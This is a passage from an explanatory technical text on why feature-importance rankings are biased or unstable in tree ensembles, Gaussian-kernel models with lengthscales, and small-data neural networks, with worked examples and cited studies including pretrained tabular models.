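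In data on 306 bladder cancer patients with 425 inputs, cancer stage rose from a median rank of 36 in ordinary forests to 1 after the correction. Doctors have long used stage to predict survival, which makes the corrected ranking more plausible but does not prove it right. The added noise makes the ranking fairer but does not make the scores correct. In the example with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, both inputs now get 1/2, but each share includes half of the credit for fitting noise.

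Corrections to SHAP have achieved less so far. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,000 cases with 50 inputs, five of them relevant, and measured rankings in the same way. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.82 and SHAP computed on unused cases scored 0.85. Their method, which counts only the part of each SHAP value that remains after small changes to the leaves, scored 0.83. A fourth method scored 0.79, below ordinary SHAP. The averages come from only five simulated tables, so differences this small may be chance. Other proposals deal with correlated inputs. For example, *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reweights the cases within each group, and Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the inputs closely related to an input before scoring it.

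None of the corrections for the bias toward inputs with many values helps with the effects of split order. When both $x_1$ and $x_2$ must be 1, adding noise to them still leaves the input lower in the tree with twice the credit of the one above it. When exactly one must be 1, the first split on either input still gains nothing beyond chance.

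## How does smoothness in kernel methods affect which inputs look important?

A kernel model assumes that cases with close inputs are likely to have similar outcomes, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006) call a basic similarity assumption in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The lengthscale sets what counts as close. The assumption works well for an input if the outcome changes slowly along it compared with the lengthscale, and badly if the outcome changes quickly, so two inputs that matter equally can get very different scores.

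### Units and scaling

Training a kernel model starts with the similarities between all pairs of training cases, which form a matrix $K$. The weights of the cases are then

$$\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where the ridge term $\lambda$ limits how closely the model follows each individual outcome. Heinonen (2021), in *CS-E4075 Special course on Gaussian processes*, points out that a Gaussian process makes the same predictions. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that treats the unknown function as random and uses the kernel as the covariance between its values at two points. The ridge term then plays the part of the noise variance.

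The simplest Gaussian kernel has one lengthscale for all inputs, so a difference of one unit counts equally in each of them. Suppose two houses differ by 10 square metres of floor area and by one bedroom. Area adds 100 to the squared distance between them and bedrooms add 1, so the number of bedrooms barely affects the similarity. If area is measured in hundreds of square metres instead, it adds only 0.01, and bedrooms account for almost all of the distance. A tree would make equivalent splits with either unit, and an ordinary linear regression would only rescale the area coefficient.

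Analysts usually avoid this by standardising each input, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) measured how scaling affects predictions. On a table of 1,030 concrete samples with eight inputs, support vector regression explained 23% of the variance in strength with the original units, 61% with standardised inputs, and 70% with robust scaling, which uses the median and the interquartile range. A random forest explained 89% in all three cases.

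Standardising does not always help. On a table of air quality measurements, it lowered the variance explained by support vector regression from 99.7% to 92.7%. It treats one standard deviation of every input as equally informative, and some inputs deserve more weight. Pinheiro and colleagues used default settings, and tuning the lengthscale for each table would probably have narrowed some of the gaps. They compared accuracy, not importance, but an input that barely affects the similarity cannot score highly on any measure based on predictions. Mahdian and colleagues also used near-default settings, so their kernel models' rankings partly reflect a default lengthscale.

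### Slow and fast effects

A sine wave shows exactly how the lengthscale affects an input's score. Suppose that the training cases lie densely and evenly along one input and that the outcome is $\sin(\omega x)$, where a larger frequency $\omega$ means a faster wave. Combining the outcomes with the Gaussian kernel gives

$$\int k(x,x')\sin(\omega x')\,dx'=\sqrt{2\pi}\,\ell\;e^{-\omega^2\ell^2/2}\,\sin(\omega x).$$

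The result is the same wave at a different height. The constant in front is the same for every wave, so one can absorb it into the ridge term. What remains is a weight $w=e^{-\omega^2\ell^2/2}$, which falls very fast as the frequency rises. Solving for $\alpha$ mostly undoes this shrinkage, but the ridge term prevents a complete recovery, and the fitted wave has $w/(w+\lambda)$ of the true height. With lengthscale 1 and a ridge term of 0.01 on the same scale as $w$:

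| Frequency | Weight | Share of the wave in the fit | Share with 100 times as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 53% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 3% | 77% |

The model fits the slow waves almost perfectly and misses nearly all of the fastest one. More cases help, because the similarities add up over cases while the ridge term stays the same. Using a hundred times as many cases therefore has the same effect as lowering the ridge term to 0.0001.

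Now let the outcome be $\sin(x_1)+\sin(4x_2)$. The two inputs have equal variance and matter equally. Shuffling an input raises the squared error by exactly the fraction of its wave that the model recovers, so permutation importance is 0.98 for $x_1$ and 0.03 for $x_2$. For a perfect model, both would be 1. The low score for $x_2$ is correct for the fitted model, which hardly uses that input, but it understates how much $x_2$ matters to the outcome. Here the model's poor accuracy would reveal the problem, because it explains only 53% of the variance. If the $\sin(4x_2)$ wave were a third as high, the model would explain about 91%, and many analysts would accept it.

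The calculation also explains why units matter so much. Scaling an input up has the same effect on the fit as shortening its lengthscale by the same factor. Recording $x_2$ in units a quarter of the size makes its values four times larger, which turns a wave of frequency 4 into one of frequency 1, and the fit then keeps 98% of the wave.

A sudden jump is a mixture of waves of all frequencies, and the Gaussian kernel suppresses the high ones, so it rounds off jumps much as splines do. A kernel model can therefore score a jump lower than a slope that explains the same share of the variance. Shallow trees have the opposite bias, which favors the jump.

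### Interactions in kernels

The Gaussian kernel is the exponential of a sum, so it is also a product with one factor per input:

$$k(x,x')=\prod_j \exp\Big(-\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The weights of waves multiply in the same way. A single wave of frequency 1 has a weight of 0.607, a product of two such waves in different inputs has 0.37, and a product of three has 0.22. With a ridge term of 0.01, the fit keeps 97% of the pair and 96% of the triple, but only 40% of a product of ten. No interaction has a weight of exactly zero, so a Gaussian kernel has no equivalent of a tree's depth limit.

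A kernel model can also use an input that has no effect of its own. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two balanced yes-or-no inputs is yes, and 0 otherwise. The first split of a greedy tree gains nothing here. But a kernel model with the inputs coded as −1 and 1, a lengthscale of 1 and a ridge term of 0.01 keeps 95% of this pure interaction, almost as much as the 96% it would keep of a separate effect of either input.

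Ginsbourger, Roustant and colleagues (2014), in *On ANOVA decompositions of kernels and Gaussian random field paths*, work out the expansion in general. If each factor is 1 plus a part that averages to zero, a kernel for two inputs is

$$(1+a_1)(1+a_2)=1+a_1+a_2+a_1a_2,$$

with a constant, two separate effects and one interaction. For 30 inputs, the same expansion contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The Gaussian kernel's factors do not have quite this form, so its expansion also has cross terms, but those made almost no difference to predictions in their experiments. They also prove that if a term is missing from the kernel, no amount of data can bring it into the fitted function. An analyst who chooses a kernel without interactions has ruled them out before seeing a single case.

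The polynomial kernel $(1+\sum_j x_jx'_j)^d$ includes every product of inputs up to degree $d$ and none higher, so $d$ limits interactions as depth does in a tree. The model is linear when $d=1$. Setting $d=2$ adds squares and products of pairs, so the model can fit the earlier four-input example, $y=x_1+3x_2^2+4x_3x_4$, but not a product of three inputs.

*Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) uses a kernel that sums all the separate effects, all the pairs, all the triples and so on, with a learned weight for each order. When predicting concrete strength, 70.6% of the total weight went to separate effects, 13.3% to pairs and 13.8% to triples. The mean squared error was 0.149 for a kernel with separate effects only, 0.157 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.089 for the full weighted sum. The first two kernels predicted about equally well, although one rules out interactions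 and the other allows them among all eight inputs. Their accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either account, and the lower error of the full sum shows that both were missing something.

The learned weights do not reliably show which interactions exist. On a table of diabetes cases among Pima women, 96.4% of the weight went to interactions among six inputs, but the kernel with only separate effects made slightly fewer errors than the Gaussian kernel (22.4% against 23.7%). One explanation is that a factor with a very long lengthscale is close to 1 for every pair of cases, so a product of six factors, five of them nearly constant, is almost the same as the separate effect of one input. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) adds a constraint that stops the terms from overlapping like this, and with it the high-order terms could be set to zero on every dataset considered. Additive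 models with pair terms use a similar constraint.

### What irrelevant inputs do to the fit

With a single lengthscale, irrelevant inputs contribute to the distance as much as relevant ones, so two cases that match on every relevant input can still look dissimilar. Adding ten irrelevant yes-or-no inputs to the two in the previous example reduces the share of a separate effect that the fit keeps from 96% to 8%, and the share of the interaction from 95% to 6%.

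A longer lengthscale recovers some of the signal lost to irrelevant inputs. With lengthscale 3, the fit keeps 76% of the separate effect but only 26% of the interaction. Irrelevant inputs therefore favour a smoother model, which gives less credit to interactions and fast-varying inputs. Even when a single lengthscale predicts well overall, the ranking it produces can depend on how many irrelevant columns the table has.

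Ginsbourger and colleagues simulated this with 30 inputs and 500 training cases, using a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting zero. When only five inputs mattered, the single-lengthscale Gaussian kernel averaged 0.75 over 200 random functions, and a kernel with just the right terms averaged 1.00. The second kernel did very badly on other kinds of functions, scoring about 0.2 when all 30 inputs had separate effects. It is also unavailable in practice, because it requires knowing which inputs matter. A kernel limited to separate effects and pairwise interactions needs no such knowledge, and it scored 0.95 when only five inputs mattered.

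An irrelevant input can receive credit even in a model that ignores it. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) describes a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for product kernels. It removes an input by replacing its factor with 1, which avoids averaging over other cases. Take two balanced inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ with values −1 and 1, and a model with lengthscale 1 that has learned $f=s_1$ perfectly. The prediction does not depend on $s_2$, and averaging over its values gives it a SHAP value of 0. Replacing its factor with 1 instead raises the prediction from 1 to 1.76 at $s_1=1$, because the training cases with the other value of $s_2$ now count in full. The SHAP values become 1.38 for $s_1$ and −0.38 for $s_2$. A very long lengthscale for $s_2$ would remove this false credit, because its factor would already be close to 1.

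### One lengthscale per input

The usual remedy for all of these problems is to give each input its own lengthscale $\ell_j$ and learn these from the data. With a Gaussian process, this is called automatic relevance determination. A very long $\ell_j$ in effect removes input $j$, so in the example with ten irrelevant inputs, long lengthscales for those ten would restore the shares of 96% and 95%. Many analysts also read $1/\ell_j$ as the relevance of input $j$.

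The lengthscales come from maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows. For $n$ cases, with $K_y=K+\lambda I$, its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12\,y^\top K_y^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|K_y|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rises as the model fits the outcomes better. The second falls as the model becomes more flexible, because a model that could produce many different datasets has to give each of them a lower probability. Shortening the lengthscale of an irrelevant input adds flexibility without improving the fit, so its optimal lengthscale is long. For a relevant input, a shorter lengthscale improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

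*Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of the method, illustrates this with 120 cases and two inputs, only one of which affects the outcome. The fitted lengthscales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and about 140 for the other. Cai stresses that the second value is large but finite, so the method ranks inputs without selecting them, and the analyst has to choose the cutoff for relevance.

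Standardising still matters with separate lengthscales because the inverse lengthscales depend on the units of the inputs. The lengthscales can adjust for differences in units, so the predictions are no longer affected, provided the optimisation succeeds. But recording an input in metres instead of kilometres makes its lengthscale a thousand times longer and its apparent relevance a thousand times smaller.

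### Curvature mistaken for importance

Standardising does not solve a deeper problem, which Piironen and Vehtari (2015) demonstrated with a simulation in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*. The outcome is the sum of eight sine waves, each a function of a different input, plus a little noise. All the inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The slowest wave is almost a straight line across that range and the fastest completes one full cycle, with the others evenly spaced in frequency. They scaled each wave to have a variance of 1, so the eight inputs are equally important for squared error. They trained a Gaussian process with a separate lengthscale for each input on 300 cases and repeated the experiment with 200 random datasets.

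The inverse lengthscales ranked the near-linear inputs far below the curved ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive* and found values close to zero for half of the eight inputs. But when Piironen and Vehtari left out one input at a time and measured how much the best reduced model differed from the full one, the average loss was the same for all eight.

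A lengthscale measures how far one must move along an input before the function bends. A straight line never bends, so its best lengthscale is much longer than the range of the data, and the kernel accounts for the line's rise with a larger overall variance. A steep line and a gentle one can therefore both have long lengthscales, which makes inverse lengthscales closer to a measure of curvature than of importance.

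This error runs in the opposite direction to the one in the sine calculation. With a fixed lengthscale, the model fails to fit the fast-varying input, so a score based on its predictions ranks that input too low. With separate lengthscales, the model fits the fast wave well by shortening that input's lengthscale, but a score based on lengthscales then ranks the input too high. The fault in this second case is in the score, not the model, so Piironen and Vehtari do not object to separate lengthscales, which often improve predictions. Permutation importance would give all eight inputs the same score in a model that had learned the waves perfectly.

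Scores based on slopes reduce the bias but don't remove it. Cai recommends the average squared slope of the fitted function along each input, arguing that it tracks the effect on predictions. But for the eight true waves, that average is 2.96 for the straightest and 9.87 for the most curved, although the two explain the same variance. Paananen and colleagues tested two scores based on predictions. One measures how much the predicted distribution changes when an input moves slightly, which is close to a slope, and the other measures how much the average prediction varies across the input's plausible values. With uniform inputs, both still favoured the curved waves, though much less than the inverse lengthscale did. With bell-shaped inputs, both gave almost equal scores to all eight.

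Evidence for the same pattern in real datasets is less direct, because the true importances are unknown. Paananen and colleagues ranked the inputs of five datasets with each method, trained new models on only the top-ranked inputs, and repeated this for 50 random splits of the data. Models built from the inverse-lengthscale ranking predicted worse, most clearly when they used only the first three or four inputs. The inverse-lengthscale rankings also varied more between splits. On the Boston housing data, both prediction-based scores ranked the same input first in most splits, while the inverse lengthscale ranked each of three other inputs first about equally often.

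### How far to trust the lengthscales

Cai gives a second reason for caution, because the data may not determine the lengthscales. For a kernel of the form $\sigma^2e^{-d/\phi}$, where $d$ is the distance between two cases, adding more cases within a fixed region determines only the ratio $\sigma^2/\phi$. A variance and lengthscale of 1 therefore can't be distinguished from a variance and lengthscale of 2, although the second pair halves the apparent relevance. The theorem covers Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel, so applying it to relevance scores in general is partly an analogy. In practice, however, two training runs can make nearly identical predictions with visibly different lengthscales. Rankings tend to be steadier than the lengthscales themselves, as one would expect if all the lengthscales grow or shrink together.

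The marginal likelihood can also have several local peaks, each with a different pattern of relevance, so the ranking may depend on where the optimisation starts. Cai advises restarting it several times and checking how much the results differ. Relevant inputs are also harder to identify when there are many inputs. In a simulation with 150 cases and three relevant inputs of decreasing strength, Cai added irrelevant inputs until there were 40 in total. The two strongest inputs stayed clearly separate from the irrelevant ones, but the weakest became almost indistinguishable from them.

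Cai still defends automatic relevance determination as the first method to try. Every major Gaussian process library offers it as a single option, it requires no separate search, and its ranking is usually correct for a few inputs and a modest number of cases. The eight-wave experiment met both conditions, but the ranking was wrong. The defence is stronger when the method is used to judge whether an input matters rather than how much, though even then a relevant input with a nearly linear effect can score close to zero.

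The alternatives in Cai's survey address different problems. Adding an artificial input that is known to be irrelevant shows how large a score can be by chance, which helps set a cut-off but doesn't correct the preference for curvature. Spike-and-slab priors, which let the model exclude an input completely, give the probability that each input belongs in the model, not the size of its effect. The projection method of Piironen and Vehtari addresses the ranking by searching for small models that reproduce the full model's predictions. These searches are slow, taking about 40 minutes for 13 inputs and 15 hours for 102. None of these methods helps when the outcome depends on a combination such as $x_1+x_2$, which calls for a kernel that can learn directions in input space.

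## Why do neural networks trained on little data give unstable rankings?

Each unit in a neural network's first layer responds to a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and the network can learn any weighted combination of them. A small dataset leaves many of these weights undetermined, so their final values depend on the random starting weights. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can therefore predict about equally well but rank the inputs differently.

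### No weight belongs to one input

In such a distributed representation, the weights leading out of an input do not show how much the input matters. A tiny network with four units and two inputs makes this clear. Let $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the most common bent function, and

$$f(x)=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-\sigma(x_2).$$

The last two terms cancel, so the network computes $|x_1|$ and ignores $x_2$. But the first-layer weights are 1 and −1 for $x_1$ and 1 and 1 for $x_2$, so summing them gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 2. Summing their absolute values gives a tie. No score based on the first layer alone can rank these inputs correctly, because the cancellation happens in the next layer.

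Many sets of weights also produce exactly the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes nothing, and neither does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Analysts therefore usually score inputs using the network's predictions (permutation importance or SHAP) or its slopes (integrated gradients). Apart from sampling noise, these rankings change between training runs only if the learned function changes.

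### What 96 cases leave undetermined

A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and one output has

$$(4\cdot128+128)+(128\cdot64+64)+(64+1)=8{,}961$$

parameters. A table the size of the electrospinning one has 96 cases, or one for every 93 parameters. A linear model of the same table has five parameters.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the error fastest. That direction is a weighted sum of one direction per case, so 96 cases can move the parameters in at most 96 independent directions at each step. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the parameters would keep their random starting values along the remaining 8,865 directions however long training lasted. In a network, the directions shift as the weights change, so this is only approximately true, and the approximation is best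 for wide networks whose weights move little.

Consider a smaller model with two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1, and four parameters:

$$f=b+w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_1s_2.$$

The true outcome is the number of inputs that are "yes", so the two inputs matter equally. The table covers three of the four combinations: neither (outcome 0), the second only (1) and both (2). Gradient descent fits all three exactly. It never changes the prediction for the missing combination, because that prediction depends on a direction in parameter space at right angles to the other three. The prediction stays at its random starting value $c$, and $c$ decides the ranking:

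| Starting value $c$ | Average effect of the first input | Average effect of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three models have a training error of zero. Permutation importance and the usual form of SHAP reveal how they differ, because both evaluate the models on recombined inputs, including the missing combination. Four inputs at four levels each allow 256 combinations, so the 96 electrospinning experiments left at least 160 untested. A real network is less arbitrary than this model, since its units respond smoothly and it makes sensible predictions between two tested voltages. The data constrain its predictions much less at the edges of the tested range, or where several inputs take unusual values together.

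### Retraining with new seeds

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small networks on each of three tables, using the same cases in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On the Wisconsin breast cancer table, which describes tumour cells with 30 measurements, all 100 qualified, with an average accuracy of 95%. The distance between two networks' predicted probabilities averaged 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in most of the comparisons the explanations of single cases differed greatly between networks. This can happen because the explanations rely on slopes and recombined inputs, which depend on how each network behaves between and beyond the real cases.

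Some apparent instability comes from the scoring method itself. Müller and colleagues repeatedly explained the same breast cancer cases with the sampling method KernelSHAP. The average distance between two explanations of the same prediction by the same network was about 83,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.21 with 125 samples. They used 300 samples when comparing networks.

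In a second experiment on the same table, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 20 networks and checked the order of all 435 pairs of inputs. They counted a pair as unstable if retraining reversed its order more than 10% of the time; the maximum possible is 50%. For the networks, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for XGBoost. To measure sampling noise, they explained a single network 20 times with different background cases, and only 47 pairs were unstable.

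The 87% still overstates the effect of the random start, since each new seed also changed which cases were used for training and testing. When Caraker and colleagues held the split fixed for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. A similar fall for the networks would leave more than half the pairs unstable. The 30 measurements also overlap heavily, which makes them hard for any model to rank consistently. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cells have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 40% of comparisons for networks and 48% for XGBoost. Networks are less stable overall because they also reorder pairs that XGBoost ranks consistently.

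Training has other sources of randomness, such as the order of the training cases and dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied one source at a time in groups of 100 networks. On their three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between networks' top inputs the most. It also caused more disagreement in predictions, although fewer of those networks came close to the best accuracy. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how much the models disagree.

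The cases chosen for the explanation matter as well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, predicted goal difference from 17 counts of match events, such as shots on target and tackles. They trained on matches from the five leading European leagues, about 5,400 in all, and then explained the models' predictions for 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. Over five seeds, the average rank correlation between two runs was:

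| Model | Error on league matches (goals) | Agreement on league matches | Agreement on university matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.180 | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| Random forest | 1.202 | 0.990 | 0.988 |

With thousands of training cases, the five networks rank features quite consistently on matches similar to the training data, but they barely agree on matches that look different. Tsai and colleagues suggest that this reflects a less settled structure in university football. Extrapolation is a simpler explanation, because no model trained on a university match and the forests stayed stable on the same 17 games. Outside the range of the training data, a forest repeats the averages in its outermost leaves, while a network continues along whatever slopes it happened to learn.

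### No preference for single columns

Networks lack a bias that helps trees and the lasso on small tables. Rotating a table means replacing its columns with mixtures that preserve the distances between cases. For height and weight, the new columns could be $(h+w)/\sqrt2$ and $(h-w)/\sqrt2$. If $R$ is the rotation and $W$ holds the first-layer weights, a network with weights $WR^\top$ gives the same output on the rotated inputs as the original network gave on the original ones:

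$$(WR^\top)(Rx)=Wx.$$

The usual random starting weights are equally likely to point in every direction, and if the data are rotated, each step of gradient descent rotates with them. Training on rotated columns therefore gives equally good predictions on average, a property called rotation invariance. A penalty on the squared weights preserves this property, but a lasso penalty breaks it, as do training methods that adjust the step size for each weight separately.

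A tree splits on one column at a time, so a rule about the weight column alone takes one split in the original table. In the rotated table, where each column mixes the original ones, the same rule takes a series of splits. A rotation-invariant network learns a function of weight alone no more easily than a function of any mixture of columns. When there are few training cases, noise changes the mixture the network learns, so the ranking gives some importance to columns that have no effect.

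In 2004 Andrew Ng proved that, in the worst case, any rotation-invariant method needs a number of cases that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Ordinary linear regression is also rotation-invariant, and its growth can be calculated exactly. With $p$ independent, normally distributed inputs, $n$ cases and no intercept, estimating the coefficients adds $p/(n-p-1)$ times the noise variance to the expected squared error. Keeping this addition to a tenth of the noise variance takes 45 cases for four inputs and 441 for 40, even if only one input matters. Ng also showed that with a lasso penalty, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. The same is true of greedy trees when the relevant inputs have effects of their own.

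Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested these ideas on 45 tables, with up to 10,000 training cases each and about 400 rounds of tuning per model. Tree ensembles beat the networks of that time, however much tuning the networks received. Three changes to the tables helped to explain why:

- Adding columns of random noise widened the gap between trees and ordinary networks, and removing the least informative columns narrowed it.
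- Rotating the tables at random left one kind of network, the ResNet, as accurate as before. It hurt the tree models so much that the networks came out ahead.
- Smoothing the training outcomes reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks, which suggests that networks had missed the irregular patterns anyway.

The rotation test is the most direct evidence that trees do better because individual columns carry meaning. The test with removed columns is a little weaker, because a random forest decided which columns were uninformative. Grinsztajn and colleagues measured accuracy, not importance, and aimed to exclude tables with fewer than 3,000 cases. Their results explain why a network needs more data to settle on the right columns, but they did not test tables with only 96 cases.

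### How networks come to weight directions

A network that starts without a preferred direction still has to develop one, and one account of how this happens relies on slopes. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how steeply the prediction changes along each input at $x$. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x^{(i)})\,\nabla f(x^{(i)})^\top.$$

The diagonal of $G$ holds the average squared slope along each input, and the other entries hold the average product of the slopes along each pair of inputs. If a model has learned $\sin(x_1+x_2)$, all four entries are equal, which shows that the output depends on the sum of the two inputs. For the earlier four-input example, $y=x_1+3x_2^2+4x_3x_4$ with inputs between −1 and 1, the diagonal is 1, 12, 5.3 and 5.3 and the other entries are zero. This ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_3$ and $x_4$ each account for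 slightly more of the variance. Like the slope-based scores for kernel models, the diagonal gives more weight to curved effects.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes $W^\top W$ proportional to $G$ in every layer, with $G$ computed from that layer's inputs. They called this educated guess the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz. In the first layer, each diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared weights leading out of one input. On 121 classification tables with about 29 inputs on average, the median correlation between $W^\top W$ and $G$ was above 0.85. The first-layer weights started near zero in these tests, and the match was weaker for networks with larger starting weights.

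If the ansatz holds, an input that already moves the predictions gains weight during training, which lets it move them further. When two inputs are about equally informative, whichever has more influence at random initialisation could pull ahead, and a new seed could reverse their order.

Kernel models can borrow this mechanism without the random start. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the result a recursive feature machine. It measures the distance between two cases as $(x-x')^\top M(x-x')$, where $M$ starts as the identity matrix, so all inputs count equally. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, describe the two steps that it repeats:

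1. Fit an ordinary kernel model with the current $M$.
2. Compute $G$ for the fitted model and replace $M$ with a power of $G$, usually its square root.

A diagonal $M$ is equivalent to giving each input its own lengthscale, and off-diagonal entries let the kernel use combinations such as $x_1+x_2$. The procedure has no randomness, so running it twice on the same cases gives the same ranking, but the ranking can still depend heavily on those cases. When Tomàs and colleagues trained the method on addition modulo 61 with a carefully symmetrical set of sums, it got every held-out sum wrong. Removing one sum from the training set raised its accuracy to 98%.

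*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) disputes the ansatz as a general law. When training with a penalty on squared weights has finished, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the errors, which gives an exact formula for $W^\top W$. The result is usually close to $G$ but need not be. In the paper's counterexample, the outcome is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and nearly every case has $x_1=x_2=1$ and $x_3=x_4=0$. In those cases the prediction has a small slope along $x_1$ and $x_2$ and none along the other two, so $G$ gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the higher scores. The larger term, $x_3x_4$, needs larger weights, so $W^\top W$ gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ the higher scores. The similarity between $W^\top W$ and $G$, where 1 is a perfect match, was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. Two reasonable scores for the same trained network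 would therefore give opposite rankings.

The counterexample is extreme by design, and in practice the two formulas perform similarly. Over 120 tables, the average accuracy of a kernel model was 83.7% without learned directions, 85.1% with the original recursive method and 85.2% with one based on the new formula. Both recursive methods also learned the kind of pure interaction that greedy trees fail to learn, in which the outcome depended only on whether the product of a few of the 50 inputs was positive. They found the right inputs with 500 cases when two inputs mattered, 5,000 when three did and 50,000 when four did.

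### Pretrained models for small tables

Ordinary networks are no longer far behind trees on tables with thousands of cases. In the football study, the network had the lowest error of six models. They still perform poorly on very small tables, as in the electrospinning comparison, where a pretrained model such as TabPFN is the stronger neural option. Its developers train a single network in advance on a huge number of simulated tables. An analyst then gives it the training cases and the new cases together, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its weights. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a recent version, lists 98 published uses in health and the life sciences, including survival analysis, where the model reportedly beat specialised methods. Because the developers compiled the list, it favours successes and is better evidence of wide use than of typical accuracy.

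Pretraining removes the main source of instability that Müller and colleagues measured, because the network is not randomly initialized again for each table. Two analysts who use the same cases and the same model version get nearly the same function. Where the cases don't determine the function, it depends on the simulated tables used in pretraining, so a ranking can be repeatable and still reflect the developers' assumptions. The ranking can also change with the next model version.

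*TabOmics* (2026), a pretrained model for tables with thousands of biological measurements, provides some evidence on whether such rankings are right. The test measured the chance that an informative input ranks above an uninformative one as the tables grew wider. For random forest impurity importance, this chance fell from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than random ranking. The pretrained model did better at every width, on 11 to 15 of the 15 tables. It ranks inputs by its attention weights, which need not explain its predictions. At 30,000 inputs, a related model called TabPFN-Wide ranked the inputs about as well as TabOmics, but its predictions were no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.484).

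Evidence on stability is more limited. The same work compared gene rankings across different subsets of the cases on eight tasks and found that the methods differed in stability. A logistic regression using only the 50 top-ranked genes reached an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.953 using all the genes. This supports the list as a whole, but the order within it could change a good deal without affecting the AUC, and other lists of 50 might predict equally well.

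Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, pretrained a model to estimate SHAP values from another model's inputs and predictions, without access to that model. They generated its training examples from networks with varied random starts, so its output is roughly an average over the explanations of such networks. This averaging should produce steadier rankings, but they don't describe any particular model. ExplainerPFN was about as accurate as methods given between two and ten true explanations.

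### What makes the rankings steadier

Fixing the random seed makes a ranking repeatable but no more trustworthy. A penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, gradually shrinks any part of the weights that the training cases do not determine. In the example with a missing combination, a weak penalty takes $c$ to 0 from every starting point. Every run then gives the same wrong ranking, in which the second input scores three times as much as the first. A penalty on the interaction alone would give $c=1$ and the correct ranking, a tie. Regularisation therefore makes the ranking depend on the choice of penalty instead of the random start, and the ranking is accurate only if that penalty suits the problem. In a real network, rankings still vary somewhat under weight decay, because training can end at several different solutions.

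Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out cases stops falling, before the network fits the noise in individual cases. It limits how far the weights move, so it works best when they start small. It wouldn't help in the example, where training never changes $c$. With a table of 96 cases, holding some out to decide when to stop also leaves fewer for training, and the choice of which to hold out adds variation. Averaging the predictions of several networks before measuring importance reduces the effect of the random start more directly.

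More training data makes rankings more stable, though often slowly. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares models trained on 500 and 5,000 cases, using simulated data and records from a clinical trial. Retrained networks gave the same patient a wider range of predicted risks than retrained logistic regressions did, and the range narrowed with more cases when each run drew a new training sample. SHAP values divide each prediction among the inputs, so they vary too.

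In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue that the error of an importance score depends mainly on the error of the model behind it. For large networks, they note, the model's error typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Even at that rate, halving the error would take 64 times as many cases with four inputs and 4,096 times as many with ten. Real tables often have a simpler structure that makes the error shrink faster.

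The choice of new cases matters as well as their number. In the example, repeating the three known combinations would leave the ranking to chance no matter how many repeats were added, but one case with the missing combination would determine it. For the electrospinning table, experiments at untested settings would probably stabilize a network's ranking more than repeats of the 96 already done.

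## How can models that predict the same rank their inputs differently?

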